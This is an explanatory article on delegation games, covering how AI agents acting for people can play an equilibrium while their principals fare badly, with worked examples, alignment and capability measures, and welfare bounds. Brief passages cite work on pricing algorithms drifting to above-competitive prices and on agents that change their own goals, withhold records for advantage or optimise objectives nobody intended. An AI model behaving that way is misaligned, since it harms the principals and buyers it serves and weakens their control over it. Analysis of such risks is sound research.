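# Does Nash equilibrium predict how people fare when AI agents act for them?

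## What does a Nash equilibrium predict, and for whom?

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. John Nash introduced the idea in 1950, and it became game theory's standard forecast for situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do, such as firms setting prices, bidders at an auction or drivers picking a road. The textbook version assumes that the people who make the moves also live with the results. This is less and less true as people and firms use AI systems to price, bid, bargain and share resources for them, often with other people's AI systems on the other side.

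The principal is the person or firm with something at stake, and the agent, or delegate, is the system that makes the moves. In older studies, the delegate is another human. When the principal and agent are different, an equilibrium can accurately describe how the agents behave and still mislead about how the principals fare.

### Games, best responses and equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number, not necessarily an amount of money, that represents how much the player likes the outcome.

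*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives an example in which two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn (route A) and a beachfront road (route B). Based on speed and comfort, a car gets a payoff of 6 from route A and 2 from route B. If both cars choose the same road, they delay each other, which lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront road. In the table, the first car's payoff comes first.

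| | Second car takes A | Second car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes A | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car takes B | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available against the others' strategies. Route A is the first car's best response to either choice by the second car. If the second car takes A, the first gets 3 on A and 2 on B. If the second car takes B, the first gets 6 on A and 0 on B. A dominant strategy does better than every alternative, whatever the others do. Route A is dominant for both cars, so in the only Nash equilibrium both take A and get 3 each.

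The average payoff there is 3. If one car took the beachfront instead, the two would get 6 and 2, an average of 4, the highest in the table. Sourbut and colleagues distinguish this best achievable average from an ideal of 6, which would require each car to have the autobahn to itself.

In symbols, a set of strategies is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy s′ that i could use,

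u_i(s_i, s_−i) ≥ u_i(s′, s_−i),

where u_i is player i's payoff and s_−i stands for everyone else's strategies. The condition compares each player's payoff only with what that same player could get by switching. The sum of the payoffs appears nowhere in it, which is why an equilibrium can waste a quarter of the achievable average, as this one does.

Most games have no dominant strategies. If sharing the autobahn lowers each car's payoff by 5 instead of 3, two cars there get 1 each. The best response to a car on A is then B (2 rather than 1), and the best response to a car on B is still A. The game has two equilibria in which the cars split up, each with an average payoff of 4, and a third in mixed strategies. A pure strategy is a definite choice, while a mixed strategy is a random choice among pure ones with set probabilities. If each car takes the autobahn with probability 6/7, the other's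 expected payoff is 12/7, or about 1.7, on either road, so it can't gain by changing its strategy. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. A game may have several equilibria, and the three here differ in which car takes which road and in whether the average payoff is 4 or about 1.7.

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game with a bad equilibrium. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting is dominant, since a player gets 3 instead of 2 by defecting if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. The only equilibrium is therefore mutual defection, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The name comes from a story about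 two suspects in separate cells, each offered leniency for testifying against the other. Two shops tempted to undercut each other are in much the same position. The two cars are in a slightly different one, because they get nothing if both "cooperate" by leaving the autobahn, and the best outcome requires one of them to accept the worse road.

Nash equilibrium predicts much less when a game is repeated. Suppose the same two players play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no known last round, and each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction d of the same payoff now. Suppose also that each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. A player who defects gains 1 today (3 instead of 2) but loses 1 in every later round, a loss worth d/(1−d) today, so neither gains by defecting if d is at least 1/2. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium. More generally, the folk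 theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can, under mild conditions, sustain almost any average payoffs the game can produce in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. The two cars in the original example could take turns on the autobahn and average 4 each. Pricing software and purchasing agents typically meet the same counterparts repeatedly, so predicting that they will play an equilibrium rules out very little.

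### When the players are delegates

So far only the cars have had payoffs, not the people in them. The delegation game defined by Sourbut and colleagues includes both agents, like the cars, and principals, like their passengers. It is written D = (S, u, û), where S is the set of possible combinations of moves, u the agents' payoffs and û the principals'. The moves with payoffs u form the agent game, and the same moves with payoffs û form the principal game. Sourbut and colleagues assume that each principal has exactly one agent and delegates fully to it, so only agents move. They leave to later work the cases in which principals also act, or in which principals and agents are not paired one to one.

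The two tables can differ because an agent's objective is something a developer has specified or trained, and it may fit the principal badly. In the original example the passengers have tastes of their own, and the first one prefers the scenic road. Some made-up numbers show what can follow. Say the first passenger gets 4 from any trip along the beach and 1 from any trip on the autobahn, traffic or no traffic, while the second passenger's payoffs match those of the second car. The passengers' table is then:

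| | Second car takes A | Second car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes A | 1, 3 | 1, 2 |
| First car takes B | 4, 6 | 4, 0 |

If the passengers drove themselves, the first would take the beachfront and the second the autobahn. That is the only equilibrium of the principal game, and it yields 4 and 6, an average of 5 and the best available. But the cars choose by their own table, both take the autobahn, and the passengers get 1 and 3. Welfare, meaning the average of the principals' payoffs, is 2. Welfare regret, the best achievable welfare minus the welfare obtained, is 3. Neither car has made a mistake by its own lights. An analyst who worked out the equilibrium from the passengers' preferences would have had the wrong roads as well as the wrong payoffs, and one who worked it out from the cars' objectives would have had the roads right. (Sourbut and colleagues go on to measure how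 far such losses come from agents with the wrong goals and how far from agents that pursue their goals badly.)

Delegation also makes the word "deviate" ambiguous, because an agent deviates by making a different move, while its principal can only give a different instruction. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) examines principals who act only through what they report to their agents. It proves that they are in effect playing the original game without the strategies that no report would get the agent to carry out. A principal can therefore have no better instruction to give even though a better move exists. In 58% of cases across 60,000 randomly generated games with private information, the most a principal could gain by changing its report was smaller than the most it could gain by choosing freely among all strategies. The two gains averaged 1.17 and 1.64. If a principal can replace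 its agent, it is playing an earlier game, the agent design game, which has its own equilibria.

### Actions, individual payoffs and total welfare

Someone who says that delegated agents will "play the equilibrium" is predicting what the agents will do, what each principal will receive, and what the principals will receive in total. Almost any combination of these predictions can be right while the rest are wrong.

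In the passengers' example, an analyst might solve the agent game and assume that each passenger gets the same payoff as their car. The analyst would correctly predict which roads the cars take and that the second passenger receives 3, but would be wrong about the first passenger, who receives 1, and therefore about the average.

A forecast can also get the actions wrong and the payoffs right. If two scheduling assistants must agree on one of two equally convenient meeting times, someone who forecasts ten o'clock when they settle on eleven is still right about every payoff. Similarly, a forecast can be right about total welfare but wrong about each principal's share. When two agents negotiate a sale in which the buyer would pay up to 100 more than the seller's minimum price, any price between those limits creates the same joint gain of 100. A theory that predicts an even split is therefore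 right about the total even if one side gets 80 and the other gets 20.

An agent's mistake can even raise the total payoff. In the first table, if the passengers share their cars' payoffs and the second car miscalculates and takes the beachfront, its own payoff falls from 3 to 2, the other's rises from 3 to 6, and the average rises from 3 to 4. But Sourbut and colleagues prove that for any margin of error, however small, there is a game in which exact equilibrium play gives every player its best possible result, while play that is off by no more than that margin can bring the average down almost to the worst possible. So a nearly correct forecast of the agents' actions may be badly wrong about welfare. Sourbut and colleagues also note that in many games the damage from small errors is modest.

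Forecasting total welfare, unlike forecasting behaviour, also requires a common scale for different people's payoffs, such as money. Multiplying one player's payoffs by ten leaves every best response, and therefore every equilibrium, the same, but it changes the total. Choosing a scale means judging how much each person's gains count, and game theory does not supply that judgement.

### Why expect an equilibrium at all?

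The definition of an equilibrium gives no reason why players should arrive at one. The usual argument starts from rational players, but rationality alone does not get there. Take the version of the route game with the heavier congestion. A car that expects the other to go to the beach should take the autobahn, and if both cars expect that, they meet on the autobahn and get 1 each. Both responded as well as possible to a belief that a sensible player could hold. The beliefs were simply wrong. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce, working independently, gave the name "rationalizable" in 1984 to the wider set of strategies that common knowledge of rationality allows. To narrow that set to an equilibrium, the players' expectations of one another must also be correct. (With a dominant strategy, as in the original route game, expectations do not matter, and the forecast is much safer.)

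Delegating decisions to software probably makes them more rational. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that developers build AI systems to optimise, which is also how economists model people, and they cite experiments in which language models make choices consistent with maximising expected utility. They also report that GPT-4 Turbo, the top model of 2024 in one set of tests, did only 33% better than guessing at economic reasoning in strategic settings. Models have improved a lot since then, so we can infer little about today's agents from that result. Hadfield and Koh also worry that training can leave a system optimising something that neither its developer nor its user intended. This concern is less dated, because making a system better at optimising does not correct its objective.

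It is harder to show that AI agents have correct beliefs. Hadfield and Koh found relatively little work on whether AI systems hold stable beliefs, revise them sensibly in response to data, or form beliefs about what others believe. Companies also tend to keep their agents' instructions secret, so an agent making a deal with another company's agent has to guess its objective. Unless the agents can inspect one another's code, the case for assuming correct beliefs looks weaker for them than for two experienced traders who know each other's business.

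Another argument for equilibrium doesn't require players to reason cleverly. They try things, keep what works and drop what doesn't, and if play settles at a point where nobody can find an improvement, that point is an equilibrium. Software can play more rounds in an hour than a human negotiator sees in a career, but this speed doesn't make reaching equilibrium any more certain. The players have to keep adjusting, and their surroundings have to stay stable long enough for the adjustment to work. A language model with fixed weights doesn't improve from one deal to the next unless someone gives it a memory or retrains it, and its opponents change whenever another company releases a new version. Learners can also stop too early. Hadfield and Koh describe simulations in which independent pricing algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level. One explanation they report is that the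 algorithms had explored too little, because forcing them to explore more brought prices back down.

The remaining argument concerns agreements that players make beforehand but nobody can enforce. If such an agreement is not an equilibrium, at least one player has a reason to break it, so only equilibria are self-enforcing. Delegation may affect this argument the most, because it can provide the enforcement that the argument assumes is missing. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews behavioural experiments in which handing a decision to an autonomous agent seemed to act as a commitment, because participants could no longer change course during the game, which left less room for emotional reactions to what others did. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to lower the costs of contracting and of enforcing contracts.

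If that is right, principals will be able to keep agreements that are not self-enforcing. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma who can bind their agents to cooperate will get 2 each, which is not an equilibrium outcome of the original game. One could argue that such players never faced a true prisoner's dilemma, because agents with better means of cooperating are playing a different game. Sourbut and colleagues set aside this way of modelling cooperation because it mixes up how far the agents' goals agree with how well the agents can work together. It also requires forecasters to know which commitments the agents can make before they can write down the game. Agents' ability to make such commitments is still uneven. Hadfield and Koh noted in 2025 that AI agents lacked the identity and registration systems that courts and credit agencies use to hold people and firms to their word.

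In the same chapter, written for a handbook on the economics of transformative AI, they ask whether games among AI agents call for new equilibrium concepts. One reason they give for thinking so is that agents can condition their play on each other's source code. Another is memory, since an agent might decline to record something to gain an advantage, or leave messages for its later self. An agent that cannot tell whether it has already moved must also assign probabilities to where it is in the game, and theorists disagree about how to do this. Preferences may also change during the game. An agent might change its own goals because doing so serves its current ones, or its user might try to reprogram it. The textbook test of whether any player would gain by deviating then requires first deciding which version of the player's payoffs to use.

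## If the agents play an equilibrium, do their principals do well?

Principals may not do well when their agents play an equilibrium, even if every agent has exactly its principal's preferences and never makes a mistake. Sourbut and colleagues distinguish problems of control, in which an agent doesn't act as its principal would like, from problems of cooperation, in which the agents don't work well together. Either kind of problem can come from the agents' preferences (alignment) or from their skill in pursuing those preferences (capability). This gives four measures, each from 0 to 1. They prove that fixing any three of these measures leaves the fourth free to take any value.

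### The four measures

Individual alignment compares an agent's payoffs with its principal's. Since the same preferences can be written on many scales, the payoffs first go onto a common one:

v_i = (u_i − c_i) / m_i

Here c_i is player i's average payoff over all outcomes of the game, and m_i is the overall size of the departures from that average (the square root of the sum of their squares). The theory allows other choices of c and m, but these are the ones in the paper's simulations. If v̂_i stands for the principal's payoffs on the same scale, and the double bars for the same measure of size, then individual alignment is

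IA_i = 1 − ½ ‖v̂_i − v_i‖.

Identical preferences give 1 and opposite preferences give 0. The beach-loving passenger and the autobahn-loving car of the route example score about 0.05.

Every outcome counts towards this score, including outcomes that no sensible player would bring about. Sourbut and colleagues considered counting only equilibria but decided against it, because the agents' capabilities affect which outcomes are equilibria, so the measures would no longer be separate. But because every outcome counts, an agent can score close to 1 and still disagree with its principal about the one outcome that matters.

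Individual capability is the share of the available payoff that an agent manages to get. Suppose that, given what the others are doing, an agent could end up with anything from 0 to 10. If it gets 8, its capability is 0.8. Formally, IC_i = 1 − ε_i, where ε_i is the smallest number for which

u_i(s) ≥ min_i + (1 − ε_i)(max_i − min_i),

and min_i and max_i are the worst and best payoffs that agent i could get against the others' actual strategies. If every ε_i is zero, the agents are playing a Nash equilibrium. If not, they are playing an approximate one, or ε-equilibrium. The measure ignores the reason for the shortfall, which could be a miscalculation, a lack of time or plain randomness.

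Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary one that cares only about the agents' total payoff. The imaginary agent's payoffs on the common scale are v_w = Σ(u_i − c_i) / Σm_i, and

CA = 1 − Σ_i (m_i / Σ_j m_j) ‖v_w − v_i‖.

The sum gives more weight to agents with stronger preferences. Agents with identical preferences score 1, and two agents with opposite preferences of equal strength score 0. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 scores only 0.05.

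Collective capability builds on the price of anarchy, which Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1999 to measure the cost of leaving selfish players to themselves. It compares the worst Nash equilibrium with the best achievable outcome, usually as a ratio. Sourbut and colleagues use the difference instead. Call the agents' best achievable average payoff w\*, their average in the worst Nash equilibrium w_0, and their average in the worst ε-equilibrium w_ε. The agents have collective capability CC if their average is sure to reach at least

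w_ε + CC × (w\* − w_0).

In the same prisoner's dilemma, w\* is 2 and w_0 is 1. Agents that make no individual mistakes and always average at least 1.5 have a collective capability of 0.5, whether they reach that average through commitments, communication, norms or something else. Agents in the worst equilibrium have a collective capability of 0. So if we predict only that agents will play a Nash equilibrium, we assume perfect individual capability but can't infer that their collective capability is above 0.

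### Good agents, bad results

The prisoner's dilemma already shows that perfect control isn't enough, and with other payoffs the loss can be almost as large as one likes. Suppose two agents share their principals' payoffs exactly and play this version:

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 99, 99 | 0, 100 |
| First agent defects | 100, 0 | 1, 1 |

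Defecting is still dominant, so the only equilibrium gives the principals 1 each when they could have had 99 each. Welfare regret is 98 on a scale from 0 to 100. Changing the payoffs from 99 and 1 to 99.9 and 0.1 would bring it closer to 100. Sourbut and colleagues use a game of this form to prove that individual alignment and capability can both be perfect while the only equilibrium is arbitrarily close to the worst possible result (their Lemma 2).

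The agents in that table have a real conflict of interest, with a collective alignment of about 0.29, but agents with nearly identical preferences aren't safe either. The proof (Lemma 4) uses the traveller's dilemma, in which an airline has lost two identical suitcases and asks each owner to name a value. Suppose the claims can be any whole number from 1 to 99. If the claims match, the airline pays both travellers that amount. If they differ, the traveller who claimed less gets the lower amount plus a bonus of 2, and the other gets the lower amount minus a penalty of 1.

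If both claim 99, both get 99. But a traveller who expects the other to claim 99 does better by claiming 98, which pays 98 plus the bonus, or 100. The other traveller's best response to 98 is 97, and so on down. Undercutting by one gains 1 at every number above 1, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 1. The loss is 98 out of 100, the same as in the table above. The two travellers' payoffs never differ by more than 3, because both depend almost entirely on the lower claim, and their collective alignment is about 0.94. With 999 possible claims, the alignment passes 0.99 and the loss becomes an even larger share of the range. The small remaining disagreement is enough to bring both claims down to 1, because it is the only thing a traveller can affect by undercutting.

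Small errors can be just as costly. Here is a game that illustrates the result about near-equilibrium play from the previous section (Lemma 5), with errors of 1%:

| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B | Second agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent plays A | 100, 100 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| First agent plays B | 0, 1 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0, 0 |
| First agent plays C | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

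A is dominant, and if both agents play it they get the highest payoff in the game. If both play B, each gets 0.99, which is less than 1% of what they would get if both played A. Yet each has a capability of 0.99, because the most it could get by switching alone is 1. Capability compares an agent's payoff with the best it could get given what the other agent does, so it doesn't count the much larger loss caused by the other agent's mistake.

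This is a rather contrived worst case. If each agent in the same game played A 99% of the time and slipped to B independently the rest of the time, both would average about 98. The loss is large only if the agents make the same mistake together and keep making it. Whether this is likely depends on where the mistakes come from, which the capability score does not measure, by design.

Suppose the agents have their principals' preferences, make no mistakes and cooperate perfectly, so that they always reach the highest total payoff for themselves. Sourbut and colleagues could prove only that the outcome is then Pareto-optimal for the principals (Proposition 3), not that it gives them their highest total payoff. Pareto-optimal means that no other outcome would make one principal better off without making another worse off.

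The reason is that agents can share their principals' preferences without sharing the scale of their payoffs. Say two agents must agree on one of two projects, and get nothing if they don't. The first project is worth 10 to one principal and 4 to the other, and the second is worth 3 and 6. The first agent's payoffs equal its principal's, but the second agent's are five times its principal's. The first project gives the principals the higher total, 14 to 9. But the agents' payoffs total 10 + 20 = 30 for the first project and 3 + 30 = 33 for the second, so they choose the second. Neither agent is misaligned, since multiplying by five changes no preference. Nobody could detect the problem by watching either agent choose alone, because it arises only when they weigh one side's gains against the other's. In effect, the scale of an agent's payoffs sets how much its principal counts in the compromise.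 If the ratio of the principal's scale to the agent's, r_i = m̂_i / m_i, is the same for every pair, the principals get their highest total.

### A bound on the loss

Theorem 1 of the same paper puts most of this into one inequality. The left side is the principals' welfare regret, and n is the number of principals:

ŵ\* − ŵ(s) ≤ (4K/n) Σ_i m̂_i (1 − IA_i) + r\* [(w_0 − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w\* − w_0)] + R

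The sum over i is the loss from misalignment. It grows with each agent's distance from its principal, and a principal with strong preferences (a large m̂_i) adds more to it. The constant K is needed because all of an agent's disagreement with its principal could fall on a single outcome. With the measure of size used above, K is 1.

Inside the square brackets, w_0 − w_ε is what the agents lose through their individual mistakes, and (1 − CC)(w\* − w_0) is the part of the price of anarchy that they fail to avoid by cooperating. Both are in the agents' units, and r\*, which lies between the smallest and largest of the ratios r_i, converts them into the principals' units. R is a remainder that accounts for the scaling problem in the two-project example. With a suitable choice of r\*, R is zero if all the ratios are equal or if all the agents have the same preferences.

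If the agents are aligned, make no mistakes and have payoffs on the right scale, the only term left in the bound is r\*(1 − CC)(w\* − w_0). If they play their worst equilibrium, their principals can lose up to the full price of anarchy. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 99 and 1, the bound is 99 − 1 = 98, and the principals lose exactly that much.

When agents are misaligned, the bound still holds but can be too loose to rule out any outcome. For the two passengers in the route example, the misalignment term alone is about 5.7, while the best and worst possible averages differ by only 3.5.

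Collective alignment (CA) appears mainly in a separate bound: the ideal average, where everyone gets their favourite outcome at once, exceeds the best achievable average by at most (K Σ_i m_i / n)(1 − CA). Applied to the principals, this bound limits what they lose because their wishes conflict, a loss no agent could prevent.

Sourbut and colleagues checked these results on randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure from 0 to 1, held the others at 0.9, and generated 25 games at each step. For each game, they found the outcomes consistent with the chosen levels of capability and averaged the principals' welfare over them. Welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to coordination being easy in such small games. They also ran games with up to 1,000 outcomes and fixed the other measures at values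 from 0 to 1. The pattern was the same, but the bounds became looser.

They also simulated 100,000 games in which they set the ratios r_i directly. With unequal ratios, some principals lost welfare even though their agents were perfectly aligned and reached the best total for themselves.

No agents played these games. The simulations assumed a level of capability and calculated which outcomes were consistent with it, so they show what the theory implies but don't test how agents behave. The payoffs were also random, whereas those in pricing, bidding and traffic have a structure that can make equilibria systematically better or worse than in a random game. The simulations left out mixed strategies because no available method could find all the approximate mixed-strategy equilibria of larger games.

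Using the theorem on real agents requires estimating the measures. Sourbut and colleagues tried this on 100 random games of various sizes, using sampled outcomes with the payoffs of both agents and principals. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability, because an observer who sees both sets of payoffs at enough outcomes can compare them directly. Capability depends on what the agents could have achieved but didn't, and an observer may never learn that if the agents' skill never changes. If two delivery robots always finish a job in an hour, an observer can't tell from their record whether the job could have taken 30 minutes. An observer who sees them only as a team also can't tell how well each would do alone. Even with data on the agents acting both alone and together, and with no negative payoffs, the method gives only upper limits on capability.

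The comparison also makes alignment easier to assess than it would be in practice, because it takes the agents' payoffs as given. An observer watching a language model negotiate for a firm would have to infer its payoffs from its choices, and it is hard to tell an agent with odd goals from one that pursues ordinary goals badly.

### When a misaligned agent does better

The theorem limits how much principals can lose, and better alignment lowers the limit. It does not follow that better alignment always raises welfare. The clearest counterexamples come from work on people whose actual preferences differ from their considered ones. Tang and Xu (2025), in *AI Plays?*, give each player two payoff functions. The "true" payoff U_i represents what the player would want under ideal conditions, an idea they take from the economist John Harsanyi. The payoff that drives behaviour, p_i, mixes this with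 a distortion D_i, such as anger or guilt:

p_i = δ_i U_i + (1 − δ_i) D_i

The number δ_i, between 0 and 1, is the player's "degree of rationality". Tang and Xu propose using p_i to predict what players do and U_i to judge how well they fare. This matches the division between the agent game and the principal game, except that here the agent and the principal are the same person. An equilibrium exists for any values of δ_i, because Nash's theorem applies to the payoffs p_i as to any others.

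One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma between two friends. The true payoffs are 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 and 0 if only one defects. Defecting also carries a guilt of −1, which is part of the distortion. If δ is below 1/2 for both friends, cooperating is dominant and they get true payoffs of 3 each. If δ is above 1/2 for both, they defect and get 1 each. In the equivalent delegation game, two agents with δ below 1/2 therefore earn their principals three times as much as two faithful agents. An agent with δ = 0.4 has an individual alignment of about 0.76 on Sourbut and colleagues' scale. Replacing two such agents with perfectly aligned ones would cut each principal's payoff from 3 to 1. Replacing only one would raise its own principal's payoff to 4 and cut the other's to 0.

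Their other example is a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each must swerve or go straight. Each gets 1 if both swerve and −4 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −2 and the other gets 2. With these payoffs alone, either driver may be the one who swerves. The distortion is an extra thrill x that the second driver gets from going straight. Going straight becomes dominant for that driver if δ is below x/(2 + x), so a thrill of 4 is enough for any δ below 2/3. The first driver knows this and swerves. By the true payoffs, the second driver gets 2 and the first gets −2. The distortion has moved welfare from one driver to the other, and an analyst who knew only the true payoffs could not have predicted which driver would gain.

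Both examples assume that all the players know one another's distortions, which is a strong assumption when the agents' instructions are secret. The two parts of p_i are also hard to tell apart. Behaviour depends only on the mixture, so many combinations of δ, U and D predict the same play but imply quite different welfare. An analyst has to learn about U some other way, for instance by asking the person. This may be easier with delegates than with divided selves, because the principal is a separate party. But Tang and Xu see AI systems mainly as the fully rational players in a world of less rational humans, and they leave open what an AI system's payoff function is.

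### Games that limit the damage

The bad cases so far are games built to be bad. Sourbut and colleagues also give a condition under which small mistakes cost little. If every ε-equilibrium lies within a distance Δ of an exact equilibrium, then

w_0 − w_ε ≤ (2Δ/n) Σ_i (largest payoff of i − smallest payoff of i).

For two agents whose payoffs run from 0 to 100, a Δ of 0.01 limits the loss from mistakes to 2. The game with the options A, B and C does not meet the condition, because both agents playing B is an approximate equilibrium far from the exact one.

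A more practical approach is to look for kinds of games in which even the worst equilibrium is fairly good. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, found that many proofs of this type rest on a single property, which he calls smoothness. Suppose that players want to keep their costs low, and let C(s) be the sum of all costs C_i(s) in outcome s. Let s\* be the best outcome. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any outcomes s and s\*,

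Σ_i C_i(s\*_i, s_−i) ≤ λC(s\*) + μC(s).

The left side adds up the cost each player would incur if it alone switched from its part in s to its part in s\*. The condition limits how much the other players' behaviour can raise these costs.

In an equilibrium s, no player gains by switching, so the total cost C(s) is no more than the sum on the left. By smoothness, that sum is at most λC(s\*) + μC(s). Rearranging gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s\*), provided μ is below 1. For traffic where the delay on each road rises linearly with the number of cars, λ is 5/3 and μ is 1/3, so total travel time in equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the minimum.

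Because the argument uses the equilibrium assumption only once, it still works if the assumption is slightly false. Roughgarden shows that if each player's loss is at most 1 + ε times what it would be after its best switch, the bound becomes (1 + ε)λ / (1 − μ(1 + ε)). In the traffic example, errors of 10% raise the bound from 2.5 to about 2.9 times the minimum. In some auctions, bidders compete for several goods at once and the winner of each pays the second-highest bid. Equilibrium welfare is then at least half the maximum, if extra goods are worth less the more a bidder already has and nobody bids more than the goods are worth to them. Errors of 10% lower this to about 47%. Small errors therefore cannot cause a collapse like the one in Lemma 5 in these games. For the game with options A, B and C, however, the same method gives a guarantee of no more than 1% of the optimum, because switching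 alone from B to A achieves almost nothing.

According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), arguments of this form cover games of routing, scheduling, auctions and choosing where to build facilities, which are close to the jobs that people already hand to software. They don't cover some other games, such as Roughgarden's example of players building links to form a network, where one player's switch can cut the network in two at unlimited cost. The guarantees are also modest. Limiting travel time to two and a half times what is necessary still allows long delays, whether for one person or a whole city.

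Smoothness bounds have a further limitation under delegation, because C(s) is made up of the players' own costs. If the players are agents, the bound limits the agents' losses, and the principals' losses may be larger. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) explains that the method does not apply if the players' own costs add up to less than the welfare cost at even one outcome. A car that ignores its passenger's motion sickness would be enough to cause this. Smoothness can therefore shrink the terms in the square brackets of Theorem 1, but not the misalignment term.

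Some results cover players who misjudge their costs, though mostly for traffic with very many drivers, each too small to affect the others. For drivers who overestimate delays by up to a fraction β, *The Impact of Worst-Case Deviations in Non-Atomic Network Routing Games* (2016) cites an earlier bound of (1 + β)/(1 − μ), compared with 1/(1 − μ) for unbiased drivers, and improves on it. Even under the earlier bound, a bias of up to 20% weakens the guarantee by only 20%. *Playing the Wrong Game* (2014) lets groups of drivers have different biases and bounds each group's costs using only that group's bias and the shape of the network. A passenger whose car has a small bias would then have some protection from other people's badly designed cars. It was left open whether the same kind of analysis works for players with different biases who are each large enough to affect the others, as the pricing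 and bidding agents of big firms are.

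## What is the equilibrium when people choose which agent to send?

In the game of chicken, the driver who got a thrill from going straight did better than the one who didn't. A principal who can choose an agent could create that kind of advantage on purpose, so the best agent to send may be one that doesn't share its principal's goals. Bounds on welfare regret take the agents as given. To predict what happens when people choose their agents, we have to start with that choice.

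### Sending an agent with different goals

Thomas Schelling coined the term "strategic delegation" in 1960 for the use of a delegate as a commitment device. A buyer who sends an assistant with no authority to exceed a price limit may get a better deal than a buyer who negotiates in person and can be persuaded to pay more. John Vickers (1985), Steven Sklivas (1987), and Fershtman and Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), applied the idea to firms whose owners hire managers.

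In their model, the owners of two firms each choose what to reward their manager for. The managers, who know both contracts, then choose how much to make. The owners care only about profit, but they can reward a mixture of profit and sales revenue. In a simple market, this has the same effect as rewarding profit plus a bonus for each unit sold.

Suppose that the gap between the market price and the cost of making a unit is 12 minus the total number of units made. If the firms make q₁ and q₂ units, the first firm's profit is

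q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂).

If the owners run the firms themselves, the first firm's best response to q₂ is (12 − q₂)/2, and the second firm's best response to q₁ is (12 − q₁)/2. Both conditions hold only if each firm makes 4 units. Price then exceeds cost by 4, and each firm earns 16. Economists call this the Cournot equilibrium.

Now let each owner reward its manager for profit plus a bonus of b per unit. The first manager's best response becomes (12 + b₁ − q₂)/2, and solving for both managers gives

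q₁ = (12 + 2b₁ − b₂)/3.

Raising b₁ by 1 raises the first firm's output by two thirds of a unit and lowers the second firm's by one third. The first firm's owner offers the bonus so that the rival's manager will produce less in response to a more aggressive opponent.

If only the first owner offers a bonus, the best rate is 3 per unit. Its firm then makes 6 units and the rival makes 3. The first owner earns 18 and the second earns 9, the same as if the first firm could fix its output before the second one chose. The bonus works because it makes the manager prefer an output of 6 when the rival makes 3. Simply announcing an output of 6 wouldn't have worked, because the rival would know that a manager who cared only about profit would prefer to make 4.5 if the rival made 3.

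The second owner can do the same. An owner's best bonus is (12 − b)/4 when the rival's bonus is b, so in equilibrium both offer 2.4. Each firm makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52. The table shows the owners' profits if each chooses between this bonus and none.

| | Second owner offers no bonus | Second owner offers 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First owner offers no bonus | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| First owner offers 2.4 | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

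This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both owners would earn more if both had managers who shared their goals, but an owner who switched to such a manager alone would see profit fall from 11.52 to 10.24. Someone who forecast the outcome from the owners' preferences alone would wrongly expect each firm to make 4 units and earn a profit of 16. Buyers gain, because the firms together make 9.6 units instead of 8 and charge less. Fershtman and Judd conclude that the market as a whole becomes more efficient.

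The result reverses if the firms set prices instead of quantities. Suppose two firms with no costs sell slightly different products, and each sells 33 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. If both maximise profit, each charges 11 and earns 242. An owner in this market wants a less aggressive agent, because a rival who expects a high price will raise its own. In equilibrium, both owners instruct their agents to act as if each unit cost 1.5 to make. Each agent charges 12, and each owner earns 252. If the firms colluded perfectly, they would charge 16.5 and earn about 272 each. The choice of agents therefore moves prices part of the way to the cartel level without any agreement between the owners, and this time the buyers are worse off.

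Fershtman and Judd also show that the distortion disappears as the number of quantity-setting firms grows. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it has no reason to distort its manager's goals. Strategic delegation therefore matters most in markets with a few large firms.

Their prediction also depends on which contracts are possible. If an owner could order a manager to make exactly 4 units, the rival could not influence that manager and would do best by making 4 as well. Both firms making 4 units and earning 16 would then be an equilibrium again, alongside the one with bonuses. Fershtman and Judd reply that owners don't know in advance how strong demand will be, so they want a manager who can adapt. But a manager who adapts to the market will also adapt to an aggressive rival. The same is true of AI agents, which people often use because a fixed order would be too rigid.

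### What rivals can see

A bonus changes the rival's output only if the rival knows about it. Suppose the first owner secretly offers its manager the bonus of 3 while the second firm, expecting no bonus, makes its usual 4 units. The first manager makes 5.5 units and the rival doesn't cut back, so the gap between price and cost falls to 2.5 and the owner earns 13.75 instead of 16.

Secrecy also undermines the equilibrium in which both owners offer 2.4. If the second firm makes 4.8 units regardless, the first owner can secretly drop the bonus. Its manager then makes 3.6 units, and the owner earns 12.96 instead of 11.52. The second owner has the same incentive, and the only outcome that neither wants to leave is the original one, in which each firm makes 4 units and earns 16. Michael Katz raised this objection in 1991. In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann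 (2004) summarise him as concluding that unobservable contracts have no commitment value at all.

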